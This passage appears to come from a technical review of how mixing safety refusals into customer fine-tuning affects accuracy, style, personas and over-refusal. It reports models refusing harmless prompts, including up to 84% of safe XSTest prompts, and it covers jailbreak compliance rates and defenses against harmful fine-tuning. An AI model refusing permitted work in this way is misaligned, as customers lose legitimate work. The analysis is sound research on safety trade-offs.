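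A loss of about 2 points for Mistral on GSM8K is plausible, but among 21 combinations of model and task, a gap of that size could also be chance. Zhang and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing or rewriting the safety examples with each dataset, and all 14 of the resulting Mistral models scored below the plain fine-tune, by 2.2 points on average. But all 14 comparisons use the same plain run, so if that run happened to go well, every mixed model would look worse. On HellaSwag, all 14 mixed versions of both Mistral and Qwen2.5 beat the plain fine-tune. Refusals are unlikely to teach a model to complete passages, so the plain runs probably scored a little low by chance. Repeating Mistral's plain GSM8K run with several random seeds would show whether the loss is real.

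### Protection and accuracy vary separately

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know which safety examples protect a model best. Their selection method, DataRx, looks for harmful requests that the model currently handles badly:

1. The program runs 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers through the model. At each layer, it averages the model's internal representations of each kind.
2. It gives any request and response a refusal score, which is their similarity to the average refusal minus their similarity to the average harmful answer, averaged over all layers.
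3. For each candidate safety example, it scores both the example's refusal and the model's own response to the same request.
4. It selects the examples where the refusal's score exceeds the model's own by the most.

For a request about defacing Mount Rushmore, the example's refusal scored 0.14, while the model's own response, which opened by praising the question, scored −0.10. The difference of 0.24 put the example near the top of DataRx's ranking. For a request about robbing the Louvre, the model already refused, and its refusal scored slightly higher than the example's, so DataRx ranked that example near the bottom.

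The next table shows the rate of harmful answers, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | No safety data | Aegis, random | Aegis, DataRx | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 59.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 4.6% | 50.1% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 88.3% | 62.4% |

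DataRx lowered the rate in every case. It also lowered the rate when the safety examples came from *GR-SAP* (2026), a method in which the model writes its own safety responses. With those examples, Llama 3's rate was 12.0% under random selection and 3.4% under DataRx.

These large differences in safety came with almost no difference in accuracy. Llama 3's average accuracy fell by 0.3 points with random BeaverTails examples and by 0.2 points with random Aegis examples, even though only the Aegis examples made the model safer. A customer who checks only task accuracy therefore can't tell whether the provider's safety data has worked. These results also don't suggest that better protection has to lower accuracy more.

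The accuracy figures for DataRx are less reliable. For both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the figures with safety examples from Aegis match those with examples from BeaverTails to two decimal places on six of the seven tasks. Different training data would almost never produce such a match, so this looks like a copying error. The figures for random selection don't have this problem.

### A drop from 76% to 21%

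Eiras and colleagues used much more safety data. They reported a "mixing rate" of 50%, which could mean a ratio to the customer's data or a share of the total. On Llama 2, with the customer's usual format, scores fell by 1.5 points on HellaSwag and 1.8 on MMLU, and rose by 1.0 on PIQA. The HellaSwag test has more than 10,000 questions, so sampling error alone wouldn't normally produce a 1.5-point loss, but a single run can't rule out chance differences in training.

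Their results on PIQA are much less stable. On Llama 3, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 87.9% when the same kind of safety data was added. The model trained on the mixed data had more training steps, which may have helped, or the run without safety data may have gone badly. On GPT-3.5, accuracy in the usual format rose from 86.9% to 88.5%. Both percentages fit a test of 183 questions, a tenth of PIQA's validation set. If the test was that size, the model got three more answers right.

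They also turned the PIQA questions into instructions, with full sentences as answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on this version fell from 76.1% to 20.9% when they added safety data at a rate of 10%. However, PIQA offers two answers to each question, so random guessing would score about 50%. If the model was right at least half the time when it made a recognizable choice, it made one in at most 42% of its responses. The rest could have been refusals, or correct answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

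The scoring program is a likely cause. Eiras and colleagues extracted answers by searching for fixed patterns of text, and acknowledged that this was harder for the reworded questions. They tried several patterns and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. The original Llama 2 scored 0.9% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, so the program must have rejected nearly all its responses. Eiras and colleagues also trained on 1% of the reworded data, about 160 examples for PIQA, so the models had little chance to learn a consistent format.

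Other results are mixed. Llama 2 also lost accuracy on the reworded PIQA questions, from 75.7% to 57.9%, but gained 4 points on reworded HellaSwag questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on another wording of PIQA rose from 61.8% to 82.0% after safety data was added. Changes of about 20 points in opposite directions suggest that the scores depend heavily on format.

A change of format can still break a customer's software. If the software expects "A" or "B" and the model writes a paragraph, the software fails even when the paragraph is right. The customer can fix this with a better parser or a clearer prompt, but neither would restore lost knowledge. A provider would need to read a sample of the failed responses to tell whether the model changed its format or lost knowledge.

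### When to expect a loss

During mixed training, the update combines a gradient from the customer's examples with one from the safety examples. The gradients conflict when they point in opposing directions, so a step that improves the model on one kind of example makes it worse on the other.

The safety share determines how much each gradient counts. Suppose that the two gradients are the same size and that c is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. For small steps, a mixed step reduces the customer's loss by this fraction of what a plain step would achieve:

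(1 − s) + s × c

Mixing also multiplies the number of steps per epoch by 1 + r. Multiplying the two expressions gives the relative progress over a whole epoch:

(1 + r) × [(1 − s) + s × c] = 1 + r × c

If the safety gradients are unrelated to the customer's, the extra steps make up for the dilution and the customer loses nothing. If they are exactly opposed, the customer loses 1% of the progress at a mixing ratio of 1%, and 10% at a ratio of 10%. These figures are approximate because gradients change during training and many programs rescale them. Safety gradients can also be larger than the customer's when refusing is new to the model. That might make a model like Mistral, which answered most harmful requests even after plain fine-tuning, more vulnerable to this loss than the others.

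The result changes if the provider fixes the total amount of training. The 1 + r factor then disappears, and even unrelated safety data reduces the customer's progress by a fraction s. At a safety share of 50%, only half the training goes to the customer's task. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses a training loss with a similar trade-off. It gives safety-oriented data a weight of ρ and the medical task a weight of 1 − ρ, so more weight on safety means less on the task. A customer with a large dataset that the model learns quickly might accept half the training, but halving it may matter a great deal when there are only a few hundred difficult examples.

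Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, measured these conflicts directly. They trained a base version of Llama 3 on 1,000 GSM8K problems together with 1,000 safety examples. More than 35% of the gradient pairs they compared conflicted, whereas about half would conflict if the gradients were unrelated. The average cosine was 0.11, so the safety updates helped the mathematics slightly on average. This model scored 47.6%. A model trained on the safety examples first and the mathematics afterward scored only 42.8%, even though about 3% of its gradient pairs conflicted, so the number of conflicts is a poor guide to accuracy.

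### What the theory of trade-offs implies for mixing

A conflict is hardest to avoid when the customer and the provider want different answers to the same prompt. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a theorem. They consider a model that minimizes

loss on the customer's data + λ × loss on the safety data,

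where λ sets the importance of safety. This matches safety data mixing closely. Dividing the mixed loss by 1 − s gives the customer's loss plus r times the safety loss, so λ is simply the mixing ratio if every example counts equally.

The theorem limits the capability gap, which is how far the model's loss on the customer's data exceeds the lowest possible loss:

capability gap ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL(x)

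The sum covers every prompt x that could appear in both datasets. D(x) is the probability of x in the safety data. KL(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the safety data's answers to x differ from the customer's, and is zero if they are the same.

For example, suppose the mixing ratio is 1%, 5% of safety prompts also occur in the customer's data, and the divergence for each of these is 20. The gap is then at most 0.01 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.01, which means the probability the model assigns to a typical target response falls by at most about 1%. If the two datasets share no prompts, this upper bound is zero at any mixing ratio.

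That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Log-probabilities must stay within a fixed bound. A single set of weights must be able to give the customer's answer to every customer prompt and the provider's answer to every other safety prompt. Training must also find the best possible solution to the combined problem. One epoch of LoRA on a few thousand examples may not meet either of the last two conditions.

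The theorem's definition of overlap is also too narrow for real models, because it counts only identical prompts. Training on one prompt changes a model's responses to similar ones, which is how over-refusal arises. A customer's model could therefore lose accuracy even if the customer's data and the safety data share no prompts. And because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, it can't prove that a loss has to occur.

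The experiments in the paper support the general idea but don't test it on refusals. Chen, Shen and colleagues first trained Llama 2 on Orca, a collection of general instructions that they treated as the "safety" data. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. The capability gap was smallest for code, which has little in common with Orca's prompts, and larger for Alpaca, which resembles them. They measured the gap as loss on the training data, and a small rise in loss may not change any final answers, so these results don't directly show how much task accuracy changes.

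The results of Zhang and colleagues don't fit the overlap account very well, but they are not a strong test of it. Harmful requests can involve drugs and poisons, so they should have more in common with medical questions than with school mathematics. With random safety examples, though, no model lost more than 0.9 points on medical questions, while Mistral lost up to 4.1 on mathematics. Differences this small may be noise, and multiple-choice medical exams rarely include questions that a provider would want a model to refuse.

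Customers are most at risk when their legitimate work includes requests that the provider's safety data trains the model to refuse. A security company might train a model to explain how a piece of malware works, while the provider adds examples of refusing nearly the same question. Improving the model on one set of examples then makes it worse on the other. None of the accuracy experiments above included such a customer.

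### Defenses that work before fine-tuning

A provider could instead try to make the model resistant to harmful data before customers upload any. One such defense, Vaccine, trains the model to keep refusing even when something disturbs its internal representations. Ham and colleagues compared it with safety data mixing on Llama 3, using 1,000 GSM8K problems and no harmful customer data. Accuracy was 41.1% with plain fine-tuning, 22.9% with Vaccine and 44.4% with mixing. Vaccine's 18-point loss is much larger than the reported error margins, which were at most half a point.

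The size of that loss depends on the model. When a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, Vaccine lowered Llama 3's score by about 18 points and Gemma 2's by about 4, but raised Qwen2's by about 3. Mixing scored 0.1 to 1.9 points higher than plain fine-tuning on all three models.

Vaccine did better in Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. With 10% harmful data, Llama 2 scored 15.3% on GSM8K with Vaccine and 15.2% with plain fine-tuning. With no harmful data, Vaccine scored 90.8% on SST2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and plain fine-tuning scored 81.5%. The paper's own method scored highest, at 93.8%. It trains on the safety and customer data together and adjusts the weight of each customer example.

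Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training reduces a model's plasticity, its ability to learn something new afterward, and that training on safety and customer data together avoids the problem. This could explain why mixing sometimes raises accuracy. The accuracy of their plain fine-tune rose from 81.5% on clean customer data to 91.7% when 5% of the data was harmful. They think the harmful examples restored the model's plasticity. But an unusually poor run on the clean data would also explain the rise, and would exaggerate the advantage of every defense in that comparison.

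Both teams also started from models they had safety-trained themselves. In Ham and colleagues' main comparison, that training used 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts. Commercial models go through much longer safety training, so the loss in task performance from Vaccine and the benefit of mixing may be larger or smaller for them.

### What nobody has measured

Apart from GPT-3.5, which dates from 2023, the models in these accuracy comparisons have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Today's frontier models are far more capable, and their results could be better or worse. A larger model may be better at keeping the customer's task separate from the provider's refusals. But customers may also use it for work that more closely resembles the safety examples, such as finding weaknesses in software.

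The tests also consist of single questions with short answers or small programs. An agent that works through a long task has many more opportunities to fail. If safety data adds a 0.2% chance of an unnecessary refusal at each step, and any refusal ends the task, the chance of at least one refusal over 50 steps is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%. A test of single questions could easily miss a change of 0.2 percentage points, yet the customer would lose almost one task in ten. An agent that can recover from a refusal would lose fewer.

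Reinforcement fine-tuning needs separate measurements because it has no target responses. The customer supplies a way to grade the model's attempts, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. A provider would therefore have to add harmful prompts and a grader that rewards safe responses. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a related experiment on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, balanced between safety and general usefulness, improved both qualities. This shows that the two can improve together, but not how much accuracy a customer would lose on a specialized task.

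## Does the model keep the style or persona the customer trained for?

A tuned model can keep its accuracy and still lose the customer's style. An apologetic tone doesn't make a model less accurate at sorting insurance claims, but it is a problem for a kitchenware shop that is paying for a warm, brisk assistant. Training on the safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues makes the assistant sound more like GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is formal and apologetic.

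The shop's assistant could lose its style in two ways. It might answer ordinary questions more stiffly, for example by sending a paragraph of formal apology to a customer with a cracked lid. Or it might answer those questions in the right voice but switch to a stock refusal whenever it declines something. The experiments below measure style in ordinary answers only crudely, and they provide examples of out-of-character refusals but no rates.

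### Style in ordinary answers

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues ran the most direct test in *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025). They cut everyday Alpaca instructions down to their core and put a style request in front, as in "Write a poem to explain the role of analytics in marketing." GPT-4o wrote the responses, which gave them 10,000 training examples in each of six styles. They used these examples to fine-tune the assistants Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

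They then repeated the training with 50 safety examples from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, either in their original wording or matched to the customer's style. The styles are phrases in the request, so in a matched example the harmful request also asks for a poem or a list. The response can still be a stock refusal.

They measure style by the length-controlled win rate. The tuned model and GPT-4o each answer the same harmless request, such as a request for a poem, and GPT-4o judges which response is better. AI judges tend to prefer longer responses, so a statistical model estimates how often the tuned model would have won if both responses had been the same length. The table below shows changes from the original model, in percentage points. The style gain is the rise in this win rate, and the last three columns show the change in ASR on harmful requests worded in the same style.

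| Model and style | Style gain, no safety data | Style gain, original wording | Style gain, matched | ASR, no safety data | ASR, original wording | ASR, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, list | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.0 | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.1, poem | 16.8 | 16.9 | 16.6 | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1, news story | 7.5 | 8.4 | 7.2 | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Llama 3.1, legal document | 19.7 | 17.3 | 16.4 | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
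| Llama 3.1, Shakespeare | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Llama 3.1, code | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5, average of six | 12.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 | +28.6 | +11.6 | −11.6 |
| Gemma 3, average of six | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 | +16.7 | +4.9 | −6.1 |

Safety examples in their original wording raised the style gain in ten of the 18 combinations of model and style and lowered it in the other eight, for an average loss of 0.3 points. Matched examples lowered it by 0.5 points on average. Matching affected safety far more than style. Training on thousands of requests for legal documents makes a model more willing to write harmful ones, and only the matched examples brought the ASR below the original model's in every case.

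The largest style loss was Qwen2.5's in Shakespearean English, where the gain fell from 12.2 points to 6.7 with the original wording. Part of this loss is probably due to luck in the plain run, since every other defense Xiao and colleagues tried on this model and style, including some that add no training data, also scored at least 2.9 points below that run.

To choose the number of safety examples, they added increasing amounts of list-style safety data to Llama 3.1's list-style training data. A small number of examples was enough to preserve safety. Larger numbers lowered the ASR further but started to reduce the style gain, so they settled on 50 as a balance. They show these results only as a graph, so the size of the trade-off is hard to state. They also tuned the number on one model and one style, then used it for all the others. The small average losses therefore apply to a very small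 share of safety data. Fifty in 10,000 is a mixing ratio of 0.5%, a twentieth of the largest that Bianchi and colleagues tried. With batches of 128 examples, about half of the updates would include no safety examples.

Results are less consistent on plain requests, which don't ask for any style. After training on news stories, Llama 3.1's win rate on plain requests rose by 7.4 points with no safety data, 2.0 with safety data in its original wording and 7.1 with matched examples. After training on legal documents, it rose by 1.0 point with no safety data, 2.3 with the original wording and 4.8 with matched examples, so the original wording didn't consistently reduce the gain. On two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, safety data in its original wording changed the gain by no more than 0.7 points in any model.

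Every styled request in the test also specified the style, while most customers want the model to use their style without being told. People who write to the shop don't ask for a warm, brisk reply. A model could keep writing good poems on request while its default tone drifted toward that of the safety examples.

### Personas

A persona is a harder test because the model has to keep it up on every request. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on each of 95 characters from RoleBench, a role-play dataset. The average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the models refused fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The model trained as Queen Catherine refused 94% of harmful requests, but the one trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5%.

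None of those 95 models was fine-tuned on safety data. For ten of the characters, Zhao and colleagues also tested simply mixing safety data into the fine-tuning data, as Bianchi and colleagues had proposed. The refusal rates here are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model and training | Role-play score, without safety data | With | Harmful requests refused, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
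| Llama 3 8B, all weights | 26.62 | 27.14 | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | 27.62 | 27.35 | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 26.44 | 26.80 | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 26.58 | 26.38 | 83.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, all weights | 28.58 | 28.53 | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, LoRA | 29.44 | 29.49 | 85.7% | 84.9% |

The role-play score barely changed, but safety barely changed either. Refusals rose in three of the six cases and fell in the other three. Zhao and colleagues don't state how many safety examples they used. An amount of safety data too small to protect the model is also unlikely to change its persona, so these results can't show that effective mixing would leave the persona intact.

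The score is also a poor measure of style, because a model that sounded less like Freddy Krueger could score just as well. It counts how many words the model's response shares, in the same order, with a reference response. Half of the score comes from general instructions, for which the reference responses are written without any role-playing, and the other half covers the character's knowledge and memories. RoleBench has a separate measure of speaking style, but Zhao and colleagues left it out because each of their models plays only one character.

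Their own method, SaRFT, protected the models better but sometimes weakened the role-play. It finds the customer's examples that seem to push the model toward unsafe behavior more than toward the role, and penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior on them. It adds no safety examples. With LoRA, refusals rose by 10 to 11 points and the role-play score fell by 1.1 to 1.4, which is 14% to 20% of what fine-tuning had gained. When they trained all the weights, refusals rose by 4 to 14 points and the role-play score stayed within 0.3 points of the plain fine-tune.

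Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored style separately in *The Rise of Darkness*. They trained two models on the RoleBench characters, generated 20 replies to each of 4,886 prompts closely tied to villains, and also trained on the replies that a scoring model rated safe enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3's style score fell from 0.644 to 0.598, while its average safety rose from 0.594 to 0.649. Mistral Nemo's style score fell from 0.725 to 0.690, while its average safety rose from 0.680 to 0.722. The added safety data consisted of replies to role-play prompts, so ordinary safety examples, such as another model's stock refusals, might harm style more. The style drops of about 0.04 could be noise, because the score for the character's knowledge rose by 0.051 in one model and fell by 0.059 in the other.

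The conflict is probably worst for characters who are supposed to be unpleasant. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prompted leading models to play 800 characters and had other models deduct points for inconsistencies. Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models often replaced subtle manipulation with crude aggression. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without it, and a convincing manipulator may just be harder to write. Safety data is a greater risk for a game studio than for the kitchenware shop, whose model can refuse harmful requests in its usual tone.

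### Refusals delivered out of character

The shop's own data probably contains no refusals of harmful requests, so in a mixed training set the model learns how to refuse only from the provider's examples, which are in the provider's voice. Using refusals the model wrote itself, as in *GR-SAP*, doesn't solve this, because they preserve the original model's manner of refusing rather than the shop's. Kim and Kim wrote refusal statements in several tones, including formal and empathetic ones, but tested them for their effect on over-refusal, not for how well they suited a persona.

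Zhao and colleagues printed a few replies, which range from safe and in character to unsafe. As Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, the SaRFT model stayed in character when it called a question about giving someone bleach "a pretty ridiculous idea" and warned of the danger. Playing Stephen Hawking, it gave a stock refusal when asked for help making bullets. A model trained with some layers frozen declined the same request "as a physicist", and the model trained with plain mixing gave instructions. One reply per method can't show how often each result occurs, and nobody in these experiments counted how many refusals broke character.

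Counting them would require a different test from the usual ones. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) distinguishes several reasons for refusing, including an inability to adopt the persona ("I am an AI and don't have personal opinions or beliefs"). But it detects refusals by searching for stock phrases, so it would count Gaston's in-character refusal as an answer. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) has a more suitable rubric, which separates full adherence to a role from partial breaks, such as a reply in ordinary language with only superficial traces of the character.

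*RoleFUZZER* also expects the model to set the role aside and de-escalate at once if a player uses a safeword, seems genuinely distressed or turns out to be under 18. A customer may want a plain, out-of-character reply in these cases, so a fair test would count only the breaks in character that the customer would object to.

A test would also need the plain fine-tune for comparison, because personas fade even when no safety data is added. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) prompted seven models to play characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds (*Persistent Personas?*). As the conversations went on, knowledge, style and consistency of character all declined, and the models drifted back toward their default behavior. They also refused more harmful requests. The default voice and the default refusals seem to return together, although the experiment doesn't show that one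 causes the other.

### How reliable are the scores?

Xiao and colleagues checked their ASR results with two other judge models, which agreed well with GPT-4o, but they report no such check for the win rate. GPT-4o wrote both the training responses and the responses that the tuned models competed against, and it also picked the winners, so the win rate may partly measure how much a model sounds like GPT-4o.

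Style can also distort the safety comparison. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that a response's linguistic style can affect how consistently a model judges its safety, and that different judges often disagree about the same response. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether adding a fixed apology sways model judges. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), apologetic language could flip judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. A judge with that bias would rate a stock apology as safer than an equally firm refusal in the shop's voice, so a provider that relied on that judge would have a reason to keep the apologies.

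This work includes few human ratings. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared their judge with 250 ratings by one author and found substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Tang and colleagues had participants talk with their characters and took the results as support for their method. Neither check compared customer fine-tunes with and without added refusals, and none of the experiments in this section used a company's own brand voice.

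Some measures of style need no judge. *PersonaFactory* (2026) counts the share of a tuned model's replies that contain headers, bullet points or emoji, which could easily show whether the shop's assistant had started writing formal lists. *Point of Order* (2025), which models speakers in civic meetings, uses three finer measures: how well the model predicts a speaker's actual words, how often its imitations fool a classifier, and how often the right speaker can be identified from them. Fine-tuning improved all three, but the imitations were often plausible without being recognizable as a particular person. Similarly, a shop's assistant could sound like a plausible retailer without matching that shop's own style.

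## How do the costs change as the share of safety data rises?

Over-refusal tends to rise with the share of safety data, but the rate depends heavily on how the provider words the refusals. Protection rises less reliably than over-refusal. In several experiments, a small amount of safety data protected the model well and a larger amount protected it less.

### Putting the experiments on one scale

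Five teams have varied the amount of safety data, but they report it differently. Kim and Kim count safety examples, while Eiras and colleagues give a percentage that could refer to the customer's data or the total. The "mixing ratio" in *GR-SAP* is already a safety share. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, kept 4,000 safety examples throughout and varied the number of general instructions. The table below gives the safety share for these four experiments.

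| Experiment | Safety examples | Other examples | Safety share | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim, Alpaca | 256 to 2,048 | 1,024 | 20% to 67% | Other examples |
| Eiras and colleagues, PIQA | about 160 to at least 8,060 | 16,113 | 1% to 33% or 50% | Other examples |
| *GR-SAP*, GSM8K | 0 to 2,150 | 7,168 to 5,018 | 0% to 30% | Total |
| Mou and colleagues, OpenOrca | 4,000 | 20,000 to 4,000 | 17% to 50% | Safety examples |

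In the fifth experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the mixing ratio for three models trained on GSM8K. They discuss the results as trends.

None of these experiments changes only the share of safety data. Kim and Kim's models trained for ten passes in batches of 64, so models with a higher share also trained for longer, from 200 updates with the smallest safety set to 480 with the largest. In *GR-SAP* the length of training stays the same, but the highest share removes 30% of the customer's examples. In Mou and colleagues' experiment, the models with the lowest share had three times as much data as those with the highest. To separate these effects, a provider would have to vary the numbers of customer and safety examples independently.

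### Over-refusal

Kim and Kim repeated their comparison of refusal wordings using 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. Each cell below shows the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered, first with 256 safety examples and then with 2,048.

| Base model | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 16% | 39% → 35% | 71% → 70% |
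| Mistral-7B | 56% → 41% | 49% → 43% | 75% → 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% → 40% | 44% → 42% | 68% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 65% → 54% |

As the share of safety data rose, Llama-3.1-8B trained with bare refusals went from refusing about half of the safe prompts to refusing 84% of them. With rationales alone, its refusal rate hardly changed. The contrast is weaker in the other models. Qwen2.5-7B refused far fewer safe prompts at the start when trained with rationales, but its over-refusal rate rose 11 points with either kind of response.

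The middle column is the most relevant to a provider that uses the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, because most of its responses contain both parts. In that column, using eight times as many safety examples raised refusals by only 2 to 6 points. Sampling error on 250 prompts is about 6 points, so any one of these rises could be chance, although refusals rose in all four models. Most of the over-refusal was evidently already present when safety data made up 20% of the training data. Bianchi and colleagues saw overcautious responses to more than half of their test prompts at 9%.

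With full responses, the rise in over-refusal might level off because, by the kernel equation, further refusals barely change a model that has already learned to refuse. These models saw every example ten times, so even the smallest set gave them plenty of training. But the same reasoning should apply to bare refusals, where over-refusal kept growing, and the cause of this difference is unknown. The amount of text can't explain it. A bare refusal averaged 89 characters and a full response 457, so the largest set of bare refusals contained less than a fifth as much text as the largest set of full responses, but it did more damage in all four models.

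The extra safety data added little protection. With 256 safety examples, no model answered more than 6% of the harmful requests on either AdvBench or MaliciousInstruct, whatever the wording. With 2,048, none answered more than 4%. Between those two amounts, three of the four models trained on rationales alone got worse on MaliciousInstruct before improving. Mistral's rate rose from 6% to 12%, then fell to 8% and 4%.

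Kim and Kim used base models and started at a 20% share of safety data, higher than in most mixtures that other researchers recommend. Zhang and colleagues used assistants that already refuse, as a provider would. In their GSM8K experiment, changes that made a model safer generally also made it refuse more XSTest prompts. Over-refusal may therefore depend more on how strongly the model has learned to refuse than on the number of safety examples. If so, safety examples that fail to protect a model might not make it much more cautious either.

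In Eiras and colleagues' experiment, models trained on mixtures with 1% to 50% safety data all refused less often than the original Llama 2, which had a refusal rate of 78%. Few models start with a rate that high. Kim and Kim found that Meta's later Llama-3.1-8B assistant refused only 15% of the safe XSTest prompts, so adding safety data could easily raise its refusal rate above the starting level.

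### Task accuracy and general ability

*GR-SAP* gives the most precise accuracy figures for a 10% share of safety data, averaging each result over three runs. It kept the total number of training examples fixed, so safety examples replaced a tenth of the customer's. Compared with fine-tuning without safety data, accuracy across five tasks fell by an average of 0.2 points for OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Mistral lost 9.3 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and 4.2 on medical questions. The Mistral averages are unreliable because its scores varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points on WinoGrande.

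*GR-SAP* found a consistent loss on two tasks, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, where all 13 combinations of model and safety dataset scored below the plain fine-tune. The losses were at most 0.7 points on HellaSwag and, leaving out Mistral, between 0.2 and 1.8 points on WinoGrande. The missing customer examples might account for this, but Zhang and colleagues also saw small losses on WinoGrande in five of six comparisons with randomly chosen safety data, at a ratio of only 1%.

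Much higher shares of safety data can do serious damage, depending on how the provider trains the model. When Mou and colleagues trained all the weights, adding more general data preserved more of the model's general ability but reduced the safety gain. They also trained models on the 4,000 safety examples alone, with and without LoRA. In the table below, the jailbreak column shows how often the models complied with harmful requests worded to get around refusals, and MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems.

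| Model | Training | Safety share | Jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | – | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | All weights | 25% | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| | All weights | 100% | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| | LoRA | 100% | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | – | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | All weights | 25% | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| | All weights | 100% | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
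| | LoRA | 100% | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |

MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 9.3% is mostly failing to choose an answer. Mou and colleagues read some of the responses and found that models like this one often refused harmless instructions, so for these models over-refusal and lost accuracy are largely the same problem.

With LoRA, the two models in the table lost at most two points on either test, even though they were trained only on safety examples. Mistral, the third model Mou and colleagues tested, lost 3.5 points on MMLU. They attribute LoRA's advantage to the direction of its weight changes, which barely overlapped with the main directions of the original weights. LoRA updates trained on finance or code overlapped more and harmed general ability more. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only three kinds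 of data.

Mou and colleagues didn't vary the share of safety data under LoRA, so their results don't show how LoRA's costs change as the share rises. None of the seven benchmarks in the comparison measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds, so a model can do well on mathematics and exam questions and still refuse such requests. Kim and Kim also used a form of LoRA, and their models refused many of them.

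### When more safety data makes a model less safe

*GR-SAP* used a safety classifier to judge responses to WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests that includes many disguised ones. The original Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the requests, and fine-tuning on GSM8K without safety data raised this to 22.9%. With a safety share of 10%, the rate fell to 0.86%, but at 30% it rose to 8.07%. When the customer's data was MATH, another set of mathematics problems, the rate was 0.62% at a 10% share and 4.54% at 30%. Most combinations of model, task and test followed a similar U shape.

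The extra data weakened the protection, but the 30% model was still safer than the original. The rise is surprising because this model also trained on fewer customer examples, which should have done less damage. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since each experiment ran three times and, at 10%, the standard deviation of Llama 3's average rate across four safety tests was only 0.19 points.

*GR-SAP* suggests that the rise in harm may come from "distributional drift", in which a large volume of added data introduces noise that blurs the line between what the model refuses and what it answers, but the paper doesn't test this. Its theory gives no reason to expect the rise, though it doesn't rule it out. The theory sets an upper limit on the loss of safety, and this limit falls as the safety share rises. One term in the limit is proportional to 1/λ, where λ = s/(1 − s) and s is the safety share,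 so raising the share from 10% to 30% cuts 1/λ from 9 to 2.3. The other terms measure how well the added data matches the model's original safety training, and they don't depend on the share.

Another possible cause is a change in the mix of examples. *GR-SAP* has the model write harmful requests and respond to them. When a response is harmful, the method replaces it with a refusal and labels the example "difficult". It aims for half difficult and half easy examples until the difficult ones run out. Fine-tuning on GSM8K requires about 360 difficult examples at a 10% share of safety data and about 1,075 at 30%. The method starts with 19,456 requests, but typically fewer than a tenth draw a harmful response, and filters then remove duplicates and off-topic requests. The supply could easily be enough at 10% but run out at 30%.

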